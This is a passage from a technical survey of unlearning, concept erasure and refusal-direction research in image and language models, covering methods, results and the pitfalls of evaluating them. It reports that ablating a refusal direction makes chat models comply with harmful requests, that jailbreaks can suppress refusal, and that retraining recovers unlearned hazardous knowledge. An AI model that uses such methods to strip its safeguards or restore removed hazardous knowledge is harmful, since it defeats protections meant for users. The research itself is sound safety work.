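Even if the bound holds, γ measures how far the activations move, not how much harm the edit does. Smoothness limits how much the pictures can change for a given movement, but they may not change at all. When the team erased dogs with two fine-tuning methods, ESD moved the activations on prompts for neighbouring concepts by an average of 235 units, and STEREO moved them by 257. Yet the model kept 94% of its ability to draw the neighbours after ESD and only 2% after STEREO.

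The evidence that erasure damages neighbouring abilities comes from the experiments, not the proof. The team tested thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open image generator, with dog, bear, horse, cat and castle as targets. They scored erasure by how often a prompt naming the target no longer produced it, and preservation by how well a classifier recognised the edited model's pictures of neighbouring concepts, relative to the original model's. Averaged over the five targets, no method exceeded both 90% on erasure and 80% on preservation. TRUST, which fine-tunes selected neurons, came close with 94% and 76%.

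The averages conceal a large difference between targets. The estimate of κ is 0.27 for castle and 0.89 for dog:

| Method | Castle: erased | Castle: neighbours kept | Dog: erased | Dog: neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 100% | 32% | 100% | 2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 83% | 96% | 63% |
| SEOT | 98% | 98% | 68% | 84% |
| ESD | 88% | 83% | 75% | 94% |

SEOT and AdvUnlearn both erased castles with little damage, and no method in the table does as well on dogs. Yet STEREO removed two thirds of the model's ability to draw related concepts such as fortresses and palaces, although castle barely overlaps with them. An aggressive method can therefore damage related concepts even when κ is low. SEOT was also less effective on prompts that only hint at a castle, with words such as "moat" and "turret". The original model drew a castle 9.5% of the time on these prompts, and after SEOT it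 still did so 6.5% of the time.

The trend is weak across more targets. The team added snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car, whose κ rises from 0.37 to 0.83, and tested four methods on them. Average preservation fell steadily as κ rose, but only from 65% to 59%. The choice of method makes a much larger difference, with average preservation on the original five targets ranging from 18% to 89% across methods.

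Part of the overlap also comes from the choice of neighbours. The neighbours of dog are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, which are all dogs. The classifier gives each picture a single label, so a picture labelled "labrador" doesn't count as a dog. But a specification that forbids every picture of a dog and protects pictures of labradors contradicts itself, so no network could satisfy it. For horse, mares alone cover 78% of the sampled region, while donkeys cover 41%. The figure for donkeys is much more informative, because donkeys aren't horses and a developer could sensibly want to protect pictures of donkeys while forbidding pictures of horses.

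### How stable is the measurement?

To estimate κ, Wang and colleagues ran 50 prompts for each concept and recorded the activations at one layer, halfway through the 50 drawing steps. They then measured the share of the target's activations that lay within a threshold distance of any neighbour's activation. The threshold was the median distance between two of the target's own activations. The number of neighbours hardly affected the result, and castle's κ stayed at 0.27 with anywhere from one to nine neighbours.

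κ depends heavily on the step and layer at which it is measured. For castle, it was 0.77 at step 10 and 0.20 at step 40, and it ranged from 0.00 to 0.39 across six layers. In SDXL, a larger model from the same family, it was 0.72. The paper relies on the ranking of concepts, which is more stable but doesn't always hold either. At the layer used to measure how far edits moved the neighbours, κ was 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat, but STEREO moved cat's neighbours three times as far as castle's. The paper cites the growth of this movement with κ as direct support for the theorem, but it takes κ from a different layer, and the support is weaker when both measurements come from the same one.

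### Networks that differ in how much they entangle a subject

Castles differ from dogs in many ways besides κ, so comparing them can't establish that overlap causes the damage. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026), Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt kept the target the same and varied the network. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, were the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences were the adjacent set, and everything else was the retain set.

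The researchers varied the overlap with selective gradient masking, which steers what a model learns from chosen articles into designated parameters. They applied it for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. They left the designated parameters in place afterwards so that every model would retain its biology knowledge, entangled to a different degree.

They then checked that the overlap had in fact changed. For 1,024 examples from each set, they averaged the activations in the final layer, so that each example became a point and each set a cloud of points. They compared the clouds with three measures:

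- The Variance Entanglement Score compares the spread within the clouds with the separation between them.
- Maximum mean discrepancy is the distance between the clouds' averages after a nonlinear transformation, so it can detect differences in shape as well as position.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance is based on how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other, averaged over many one-dimensional projections.

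On all three, biology moved further from the retain set as the share of masked training grew, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

They applied three unlearning methods to each model. Weighted gradient ascent raises the error on biology text, especially on words that the model predicts confidently, while continuing to train on the retain set. Weight divergence regularisation trains on the retain set while pushing the parameters away from their original values. RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP benchmark, steers activations on the forget set towards random directions and holds the others in place. The comparison is between models that had lost the same amount of biology, measured as a rise of 0.4 in the loss:

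| Method | Retain cost in the most entangled model, relative to the least entangled | Cost to the adjacent set |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times | about 4 times |
| Weight divergence regularisation | about 1.3 times, with overlapping errors | same order, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | about 4 times | no clear order |

The data and the unlearning methods were the same for every model, so neither can explain the difference. The result is therefore the most direct evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage. The size of the effect is less certain, because the factor of four for RMU is a ratio between very small losses, about a hundred times smaller than those under weight divergence regularisation, and one of the less disentangled models did as well under RMU as the most disentangled ones.

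Wybitul and colleagues caution that their training may have changed more than entanglement. For example, masking concentrates biology in a few parameters, so removal may have become easier because the knowledge was in one place rather than because its representations overlapped less with others. There is also some evidence of side effects, since the retain and adjacent sets drifted apart by a quarter to a third as much as biology and the retain set did, even though masking treated them alike. Finally, they measured forgetting by the loss immediately after the edit, so some of the removals that became easier might also be easy to reverse.

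### Facts that share a paragraph

Entanglement can also depend on how the training text presents the facts. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned three language models on 862 facts about 100 invented people. Each training passage was a short biography that combined all the facts about one person. They then tried to remove 100 facts chosen at random, so most passages contained some facts to remove and some to keep.

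The researchers scored each attempt by the area under a curve that plots retained knowledge against target knowledge as the unlearning gets stronger. A score of 0.5 means the model loses both at the same rate, so the method is not selective. The scores ran from 0.45 to 0.61. When the researchers instead removed everything about 12 people, so that the target followed the boundaries between passages, every score improved by 0.02 to 0.13.

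That improvement could have come from the change of target, since facts about other people are less closely related to the ones removed. To rule this out, the researchers returned to the original 100 facts but rewrote each biography as separate sentences, one for each fact. When they used newly worded descriptions of the target facts for unlearning, scores rose from 0.45–0.56 to 0.57–0.69. The facts to remove and the facts to keep were the same in both cases, so at least some of the difficulty must come from the wording of the training text rather than from the facts.

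If two networks know the same facts, and the facts are harder to remove from one because of how it learned them, a failure to remove them doesn't mean they are inseparable from the task. Wu and colleagues tried only two removal methods, neither of which used any retained text, so the facts may be separable even in the network where removal was harder. They also worked with fine-tuned models, and knowledge of virology acquired from thousands of differently worded documents during pretraining may behave differently.

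### Which facts leak

Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, found that whether highly connected facts are the hardest to remove depends on the unlearning method. They measured entanglement from text, without looking inside the network. For the Harry Potter books and for Wikipedia articles about US senators, they built a graph that links people, places and other entities mentioned together. A prompt has a high entanglement score if it names many entities close to the most central ones.

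Before any unlearning, prompts with higher scores more often drew out the correct fact in four language models, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. One unlearning method then trained the models to give generic continuations in place of the facts. The correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33, so more connected facts were still more likely to leak. The other method used gradient ascent on the target text, with a penalty for changing other answers. The correlations became negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, so more connected facts were now less likely to survive. The paper suggests that connected facts share parameters with many other targets, so gradient ascent damages those parameters repeatedly.

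To test whether the connection is causal, they reworded prompts to name more entities without changing the question. The rewording raised recall on low-scoring prompts from 11% to 69% after the generic-continuation method, but lowered it from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. These opposite effects support their account, although naming an extra character also supplies an extra clue. Their results for prompts that appealed to authority fit less well. These prompts had the highest average scores, yet they raised recall after gradient ascent in every model, by 5 to 17 percentage points. The score evidently doesn't capture everything about a prompt that affects recall.

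Shah and colleagues also used the scores to predict which prompts would still produce the correct fact. Their best predictor ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 83% of the time. This probably overstates how well a developer could predict leaks, because the test included answers from models before unlearning, and it's easy to predict that those models recall more. The predictor also needs the developer's choice of unlearning method as an input. Entanglement alone would have given the wrong ranking for one of the two methods.

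### What a high overlap score justifies

A high score is a good reason to look closely at particular neighbours and to prefer methods that explicitly protect them. If vaccine development lies much closer to the hazardous material than chemistry does, it should have its own tolerance and test. If several different kinds of method then fail, the measured overlap supports the conclusion that the property is inseparable in this network.

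An intervention may still be worth trying despite overlap. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for removing one kind of image from a classifier while keeping closely related kinds. The method first raises the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on distant examples constant. It then retrains on the related images, after subtracting from each update the part that would change the loss on the forget set or the distant examples.

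Cheng and colleagues' first version of the second stage failed. The average loss on the forget set stayed constant, but accuracy on it rose. Retraining had restored accuracy on the forgotten images that most resembled the related ones, while a higher loss on the rest kept the average steady. When they also penalised changes in the distribution of losses, the method removed the target and largely preserved performance on the related images. They count poor performance on the target as forgetting, which is a weaker standard than resemblance to a network that never learned it. The result shows that a method can meet this weaker standard while preserving performance on closely related images.

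A high score also cannot establish that a property is inseparable from the task, because the score applies to only one trained network. Both castle's κ and the separation of biology on Wikipedia varied widely between networks with similar abilities. Only logical overlaps, such as the one between dogs and labradors, hold in every network, and a developer can find those by reading the specification.

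Before relying on any score, an evaluator should compute it for two plainly unrelated concepts. When Wang and colleagues adapted κ to FLUX, an image generator with a different architecture, κ was 0.97 or above for dog, cat and castle, but it was also 0.99 for airplane and teapot. Without the airplane and teapot result, the other scores would have looked like proof of almost complete entanglement. They concluded that κ couldn't distinguish concepts in FLUX, although erasing dogs, cats or castles from the model did badly damage neighbouring concepts.

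## Removing a candidate component and measuring what else changes

An overlap score is only a prediction, so the developer eventually has to remove something and measure what else changes. The usual approach is to find where the network represents the property and edit there. This assumes that editing the place where information appears can remove it. Experiments testing this assumption have given mixed results.

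### Tracing a fact and overwriting it

Most of these experiments concern facts, which are easy to check. One common way to locate a fact is *causal tracing*. When a language model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", it gives "Seattle" a probability of 92%. Adding random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.1%. The researcher then repeats the noisy run, but copies in some layers' activations from the run without noise. If the probability rises to 46%, the copied activations have restored half of the lost probability, so they must carry information about the city.

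Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters. They also overwrote each fact with a false one, using a method that makes a small change to a single layer, and repeated this at nine layers. If the best place to edit a fact is where tracing finds it, edits should work better at layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, which the method edits by default, edits worked slightly worse for facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

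The percentages overstate the case a little. The edits scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from failures at the last layer, leaving little for tracing to predict at the others. But it is striking that the edits worked at almost every layer. Each layer adds its output to a running total that it passes on, so an edit in one layer can change what later layers receive or outweigh what earlier ones contributed. A developer can therefore make a network give a new answer without changing the parameters that store the old one.

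### Planting knowledge in known parameters

Causal tracing might have pointed to the wrong layers. Two teams avoided this problem by choosing in advance where a network would store new knowledge.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, trained two open models of seven to eight billion parameters on 90% of a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, letting every parameter change. They then trained the models on the remaining 10%, changing only a randomly chosen tenth of the *value vectors*, the parts of a language model that many researchers think store facts. Finally, they tried to make the models forget that 10% of the questions and answers by changing only the value vectors trained on it, or only a different random tenth.

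Knowing the right place made no detectable difference with any of the four unlearning methods on either model (every p-value was above 0.3). With one method on Llama 3.1, the score for the trade-off between forgetting and retaining was 0.619 in the right place and 0.625 in the wrong one. Three published techniques for finding where knowledge is stored all gave a worse trade-off than a random choice of value vectors on both models.

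Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) were more favourable to localisation in *LACUNA*. They planted the email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driving licence numbers of invented people in models of one and seven billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's data change only its own randomly scattered 5% of the eligible parameters. Three groups were the forget set and the other three were the retain set.

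The team then ran three existing unlearning methods and scored how well each one's changes picked out the parameters holding the forget set, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For comparison, they confined a simple gradient-based method to the correct parameters. These are the results for email addresses in the larger model:

| Method | Forget set still reproduced | Retain set still reproduced | Probability of retained answers | Change in MMLU (points) | Localisation score |
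|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 37.1% | 69.2% | 1.5% | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 1.6% | 100% | 0.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 9.8% | 100% | 100% | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| Confined to the correct parameters | 1.6% | 100% | 99.9% | −1.5 | 0.911 |

Each existing method does badly on some measure, and no single measure shows all the damage. After MemFlex, the model still ranked each piece of a retained answer first, but the probability it gave to the whole answer fell almost to zero. SimNPO looks excellent on the retain set, but it lowered the model's score on the general exam by 29 points, and by between 25 and 31 points across the four kinds of data. It lowered the smaller model's score by less than three points.

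The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the experiment with invented authors, the knowledge to keep had shaped every parameter, including the 10% that later learned the target, so editing that 10% disturbed both. In LACUNA, the knowledge about the people to keep was in separate parameters, which the confined edit couldn't touch. Knowing where the target is stored probably helps when the knowledge to keep is somewhere else, and helps much less when both are in the same parameters. LACUNA also can't isolate the effect of location, because the confined edit used a different training objective from the other three methods. Isolating it would require running the same objective on the wrong parameters too.

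### Which stage of the computation to edit

Location may also matter because components do different jobs. When a language model recalls a fact, early and middle layers look up information about the subject, and later components extract the part that answers the question. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that methods like causal tracing tend to pick out the extraction stage, because it has the most direct effect on the answer. Editing that stage can hide a fact that the network still looks up.

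In one study, researchers edited three open models of seven to nine billion parameters to link 16 or 64 athletes to the wrong sport. They used the same fine-tuning method throughout, varying only which parts of the model they edited, and matched the number of parameters between the main locations. All the edits used a fill-in-the-blank sentence. Only edits to the lookup layers carried over substantially to multiple-choice questions, where they produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than edits elsewhere. After edits to the traced components, a simple classifier could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly. Retraining on half the athletes then recovered up to 63% of the hidden facts about the other half, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

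The classifier result is weaker than it looks because the team had used similar classifiers to find the lookup layers. The retraining figures come from only one of their tasks, because in the others the facts were either too easy or too hard to relearn, regardless of where the edit was made. But the multiple-choice result has neither problem, and other work supports the general idea. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified vectors in the weights of two open models that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use, whereas directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge.

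If an edit at a traced component fails, the method is at fault, and the developer should next try components that do a different job. If the edit succeeds, the developer still has to check whether the network has kept the property in a form that a different kind of question can reveal.

### The refusal direction

Dispositions raise the same problems, and refusal is a well-studied example. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. They want to keep that behaviour but remove *over-refusal*, where the model also refuses harmless requests.

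Researchers often look for refusal with a *difference of means*. They record the network's activations on requests that it refuses and on harmless requests that it answers, average each group, and subtract one average from the other:

r = mean(refused) − mean(answered), and r̂ = r / |r|

The vector r̂ has length 1 and points from the answered group to the refused group. To ablate it, they subtract from every activation x its *projection*, which is the part of x that lies along r̂:

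x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

In an invented two-dimensional example, the average activation is (5, 6) on refused requests and (2, 2) on answered ones. Then r is (3, 4), with length 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The component along r̂ is 7.8 for the refused average and 2.8 for the answered average. Ablation sets both components to zero. This removes the difference between the groups, but it also moves the average activation on harmless requests by 2.8 units, so we should expect some effect on ordinary behaviour.

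*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported this experiment on 13 open chat models. Ablating the direction made the models comply with harmful instructions they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Ablation hardly changed scores on tests of general knowledge. For a time, refusal looked like a clear example of a separable component, although ablation had one consistent side effect, a lower score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Some TruthfulQA questions concern stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to subjects that chat models refuse to discuss, so the test works as an adjacent set.

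### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal in three open chat models. Some kinds concern safety, such as refusals to produce hate speech or help with a crime. Others concern requests that are too vague to answer or that need abilities the model lacks. The directions were clearly different. Typical pairs had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, or angles of about 53 to 66 degrees, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

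The directions also had a large part in common. Ablating a direction that represented all eleven kinds together reversed 70% to 87% of the models' refusals of harmful requests. Ablating most of the individual directions reversed only 0% to 14% of these refusals in Gemma 2 and 14% to 39% in Llama 3.

Exactly how much the kinds of refusal share is unclear, because two of the results are hard to reconcile. Joad and colleagues write that ablating the general safety direction made safety refusals collapse, while 30% to 50% of the refusals of vague or impossible requests remained. But in the pooled test, ablating that direction reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals.

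The team also tested the directions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that the unmodified model refused exactly half of each. Adding any of the eleven directions to Gemma 2's activations raised its refusal rate to 92–100% on harmful requests and 93–100% on harmless ones, so the share of correct decisions stayed at about 50%. Moving along these directions changes how readily the model refuses without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. When a direction is added strongly enough that the model refuses nearly everything, any two directions will give similar results, but the team reports broadly the same trade-off at lower strengths.

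A developer therefore can't use any of these directions to remove over-refusal while keeping the other refusals. This is a failure of the method, and there is already some evidence against the stronger conclusion that over-refusal can't be separated from other refusals. Joad and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Kim (2026), who trained models on reasons for refusing instead of stock phrases. The models refused fewer harmless requests and remained as safe.

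The directions do affect how the model refuses. The direction for vague requests produced short expressions of confusion, and some of the safety directions produced moral judgements. To explain this, the team used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into a dictionary of features. They found a small core of features that are active in many kinds of refusal, and a long tail of features that are specific to one or a few kinds. Pushing along any of the directions makes the core features more active, which would explain why the refusal rates are so similar.

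### Recognising harm and wording the refusal

A model might recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in multilingual models, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, at different positions in the text. Some jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards) suppressed the refusal but left the representation of harm in place. Anyone who reports that an edit removed "the safety behaviour" should therefore say which of the two they mean. A monitor that reads harmfulness from the activations might still work on a model that no longer refuses.

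The wording of a refusal can also change while the decision to refuse stays the same. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" In Gemma 2, the directions that best separated each group from ordinary questions were about 75 degrees apart. The model still refused over 80% of questions about itself when a direction for harmful requests was added to its activations, but its use of words about danger, harm and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. In response to a request to see its guidelines, it said it wouldn't assist with illegal activities. Random directions of the same size produced between 1.1 and 2.2 danger, harm and illegality words per 100 tokens.

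An evaluator who detects refusals by looking for stock phrases can mistake a change of wording for a change in behaviour. This happened in part of the same study. When the researchers ablated features linked to questions about the model, their phrase-based measure of refusal fell from 100% to 35%. According to a language model that judged the answers, formal refusals fell only from 65% to 40% of the answers, evasive replies rose from 35% to 50%, and the ablated model disclosed little more than before.

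### Reasoning models

Refusal seems harder to remove cleanly from newer models, which often write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) studied four open reasoning models and found that the decision to refuse often forms in the chain of thought. In one model, on requests where the outcome varied from run to run, the first sentence of the chain of thought often determined whether the model refused. The directions they computed from the prompt had little in common with those they computed from the chain of thought.

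Ablating a refusal direction reduced the share of 487 test requests that the models refused from between 30% and 93% to between 0% and 8%. But it also usually lowered scores by 5% to 30% of their original value on three reasoning tests, which covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a mixture of harder puzzles. A score of 60%, for example, would fall to between 42% and 57%. With one version of the direction, the largest model failed to finish its reasoning 40% of the time, up from 2%.

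Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that a single direction separates refusal from general ability less cleanly in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. They may well be right, but the two kinds of model were also tested differently. The 2024 work relied mainly on short questions, while in a long chain of reasoning a small disturbance can cause an error at many points. The competition mathematics test also has only 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by more than three percentage points. Running the same short knowledge tests on both kinds of model would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

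The side effects vary a great deal with what the researchers chose to measure:

| Change to the network | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction ablated in chat models (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*) | general knowledge | little change |
| The same | truthfulness | fell consistently |
| Safety direction ablated in chat models (Joad and colleagues) | refusal of harmless requests | fell almost to zero |
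| The same | refusal of vague or impossible requests | 30–50% remained |
| Any of eleven directions added in Gemma 2 (Joad and colleagues) | refusal of harmless requests | rose from 50% to 93–100% |
| Refusal direction ablated in reasoning models (Yamaguchi and colleagues) | mathematics, science and general reasoning | usually fell by 5–30% of the original score |

From the first row alone, refusal would seem separable in these networks. The specification therefore has to define in advance which of the other rows count toward that judgment.

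### Random components and neighbouring abilities

If an ability declines after an ablation, the removed component may have been necessary for it, or the network may perform worse after any disturbance. The standard check is to ablate a random component, which has to be comparable with the real one for the test to be fair. For example, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, ablated attention heads that help a model choose a letter in multiple-choice tests. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers, which changed almost nothing.

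Controls for directions need more care, because removing a random direction from a large space usually changes very little. In a layer with d neurons, a random direction carries on average 1/d of an activation's squared length. With 4,000 neurons, that is typically about 1.6% of the length itself. A direction computed from a difference of means can carry far more, so ablating it can disturb the network much more than ablating a random one. The evaluator should choose random directions, or combinations of them, whose removal moves the activations by a similar distance. For the reasoning models, that comparison would help show whether the lost performance is specifically related to refusal.

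Random controls also don't show which neighbouring abilities the edit has damaged. The evaluator has to test those directly, in the format people will use. Epifantsev and colleagues gave two models the WMDP questions with and without the answer options. The models almost never refused a multiple-choice question, even when they refused most attempts at the open-ended version, and they chose the correct option about as often for questions they tended to refuse in open-ended form as for the rest. When the researchers removed the refusal direction, the probabilities of the multiple-choice answers hardly changed. An edit could therefore remove refusal without changing the WMDP score, so a developer who has to preserve refusal also needs to test with open-ended questions.

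### Components that compensate

Ablation can also mislead when another component compensates for the one removed. Suppose either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour. Ablating only one changes nothing, so an evaluator who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Joad and colleagues mention a case of this kind in refusal, where Prakash and colleagues (2026) found "hydra" features that stay dormant until someone suppresses earlier ones.

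The remedy is to ablate suspected components together as well as separately, and to check which remaining components become more active. Testing every combination isn't feasible, since 20 components have 190 pairs and more than a million subsets. If ablating a component alone has no effect, that is poor evidence that the component is irrelevant, and a property that survives single ablations may still be separable.

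Removing a component can also strengthen another behaviour that the component had been suppressing. When Epifantsev and colleagues ablated ten of the heads that choose an answer letter in Llama 3.1, the probability of the correct letter fell from 77% to about 64%, and the probability of a token that typically begins a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Those heads don't produce refusals, and most likely they normally suppress them. A new behaviour after an ablation may therefore come from components that the evaluator didn't ablate.

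Even perpendicular directions can affect each other in this way. Khindkar and Povarova cite work on refusal by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), which found that two perpendicular directions need not be independent when someone intervenes on them. The angle describes one layer, and later layers can combine the two directions. To find out whether two directions are independent, an evaluator has to ablate one and measure whether the other still has its usual effect.

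### Directions that work for the wrong reason

A direction can pass two convincing tests and still play no part in the behaviour. Suppose that two numbers, u and v, describe the activations in a layer. The first, u, is 1 on harmful requests and −1 on harmless ones, but no later layer uses it. The second, v, is always 0 on ordinary inputs, but if it became negative, later layers would make the network less likely to refuse. The network actually decides whether to refuse through a different pathway.

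The direction halfway between the two, (1, 1)/√2, separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly because it includes u. Ablating it changes the activation on a harmful request from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5). The network then refuses less often, because the edit has pushed v to a negative value that it never normally takes, and this happens to counteract a mechanism elsewhere. The direction therefore appears to represent harm and to cause refusal, although it does neither in the unedited network.

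The evaluator can catch this by testing the two parts separately. Ablating u alone has no effect on refusal, and ablating v alone has no effect either, because v was already zero. In a real network it isn't obvious how to split a direction, but the evaluator can at least check that the edited activations stay within the range that ordinary inputs produce. This matters for separability because the real mechanism can survive intact, so the property may return as soon as further training or an unusual prompt offsets the artificial push.

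### Double dissociation

The most demanding design is the double dissociation, the two-way test that Saha and colleagues applied to small recurrent networks. It comes from neuropsychology, where some people with amnesia can repeat a string of digits normally but struggle to learn anything new. Other patients can repeat only one or two digits, yet they learn normally. The first pattern alone would be weak evidence for two separate memory systems, because learning might be the harder task and so suffer first from any damage, but the second pattern rules out that explanation.

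Khindkar and Povarova's ablations come close to this design:

| Features ablated | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of questions about the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Linked to harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Linked to questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

Removing random features had no effect on either rate. But each category has only 10 to 20 prompts, so each prompt accounts for 5 to 10 percentage points. Both rates also start at 100%, and the model's tendency to refuse could weaken considerably before it complied with any request. An evaluator would learn more from borderline requests that the model refuses about half the time.

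The result also depends on the measure. The 35% figure comes from the phrase-based measure, which fell much further than the judged rate of formal refusals. On a compliance scale from 0 to 5, ablating the first set of features raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.50). Ablating the second set raised compliance with questions about the model by only 0.20, and the interval included zero. The two kinds of refusal dissociate in both directions when measured by wording, but in only one when measured by compliance. When the researchers repeated the ablation at a later layer, removing the features for harmful requests also increased compliance with questions about the model.

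Critics of the method in neuropsychology have long pointed out that researchers write up the rare patient with a striking pattern and seldom the many with mixed impairments. Someone who searches through thousands of possible ablations faces the same problem, since a few will appear by chance to dissociate two tasks. The evaluator should choose the components using one set of prompts and measure their effects on another.

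Two tasks can show a perfect double dissociation and still share many neurons. For example, in a layer of 100 neurons, one task might use neurons 1 to 70 and another might use neurons 31 to 100. Ablating the first 30 neurons harms only the first task, and ablating the last 30 harms only the second, but both tasks use the 40 in between. After the first ablation, the network may still perform part of the first task with those 40 neurons, and removing them too would damage the second task. The dissociation shows that each task has some neurons of its own, but separability depends on whether removing only those neurons is enough to eliminate the task.

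## Testing whether the property can be relearned

A network that has lost its knowledge of biology can give the same answers as one that still contains it but doesn't use it. Further training can distinguish them, because a network that still contains the knowledge usually needs little retraining to start using it again, while one without it has to learn the subject from scratch.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used two unlearning methods, LLMU and RMU, to remove biology from two open chat models. They then trained the edited models on general web text and measured accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions at each stage:

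| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 64.6% | 7.4% | 64.7% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 64.6% | 9.7% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3, LLMU | 69.6% | 11.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama 3, RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 69.5% |

In most cases, 100 training steps were enough for a full recovery. A model can't learn several years of biology from such a small amount of miscellaneous text, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the edited models. The results before retraining also hinted at this. Guessing would earn 25%, so a score of 7.4% means the model mostly failed to answer. When it did answer, it was right 47% of the time.

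Retraining on unrelated text doesn't always bring hidden knowledge back, so a stronger test retrains the network on the subject itself. But if the knowledge then reappears, it's unclear whether it was still in the network or was learned from the retraining data.

### Removal as zero information

To resolve the ambiguity, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a definition. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. Now imagine that it had been 1949, that every document had given that year, and that a developer had trained and edited a network in the same way. If the edit removes the fact completely, the edited weights in the two cases don't differ in any predictable way. In symbols, with Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning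 method:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits the edited weights provide about the answer. If both years are equally likely beforehand, the answer contains one bit. Suppose someone who studies the edited weights can name the right year 75% of the time. A standard inequality then guarantees that the weights provide at least 0.19 bits about the answer. But someone who is right only half the time may just be bad at reading the weights, so a test like this can prove that information remains but not that it is gone.

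The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess. A network that has learned roughly what the World Health Organization is can exclude a medieval founding date without having learned the actual one.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Nobody can rerun history with a different founding date, so Deeb and Roger's test uses many facts in place of many histories:

1. Collect facts that are independent, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest. The year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain reveals nothing about the year Pac-Man came out.
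2. Divide the facts at random into five groups of 157. Four groups, with 628 facts, form the training set T. The fifth forms the held-out set V.
3. Unlearn all the facts, in both T and V.
4. Retrain the edited network on T.
5. Measure its accuracy on V.
6. Retrain the original network on T in the same way, and measure its accuracy on V for comparison.

The retraining never includes the facts in V, and the facts in T don't imply them. If the retrained network answers questions about V better than a network never trained on those facts, its weights must have already stored the information. The test works on methods that train a network to withhold stored facts in general, because retraining on T stops the withholding for V as well.

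Deeb and Roger applied the test mainly to Llama 3, with eight billion parameters, using four datasets:

| Dataset | Content | How the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | dates of 20th-century events | pretraining |
| MMLU | exam questions, sorted into groups of subjects with little in common | pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | hazard questions, without near-duplicates or tests of skill | pretraining |
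| Random Birthdays | birth years of invented people | fine-tuning |

They tried RMU and two other unlearning methods. One, gradient difference, raises the error on the forget set while training normally on the retain set. The other trains the model on incorrect answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5% of its original value. For retraining, they tried six learning rates and kept the best result, since a determined attacker would do the same.

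On all three datasets of pretrained knowledge, every edited model regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. On the invented birthdays, the figure was also high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods.

To check the test, the researchers built a model that was certain to contain hidden knowledge. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of those birthdays by training only the second half, which left the knowledge in the first half intact. The unlearning reduced accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 35%, and retraining on T raised it to 83%. The test can still miss knowledge if each fact is hidden in a separate place, because recovering one fact then doesn't help recover the others.

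### Calculating a recovery rate

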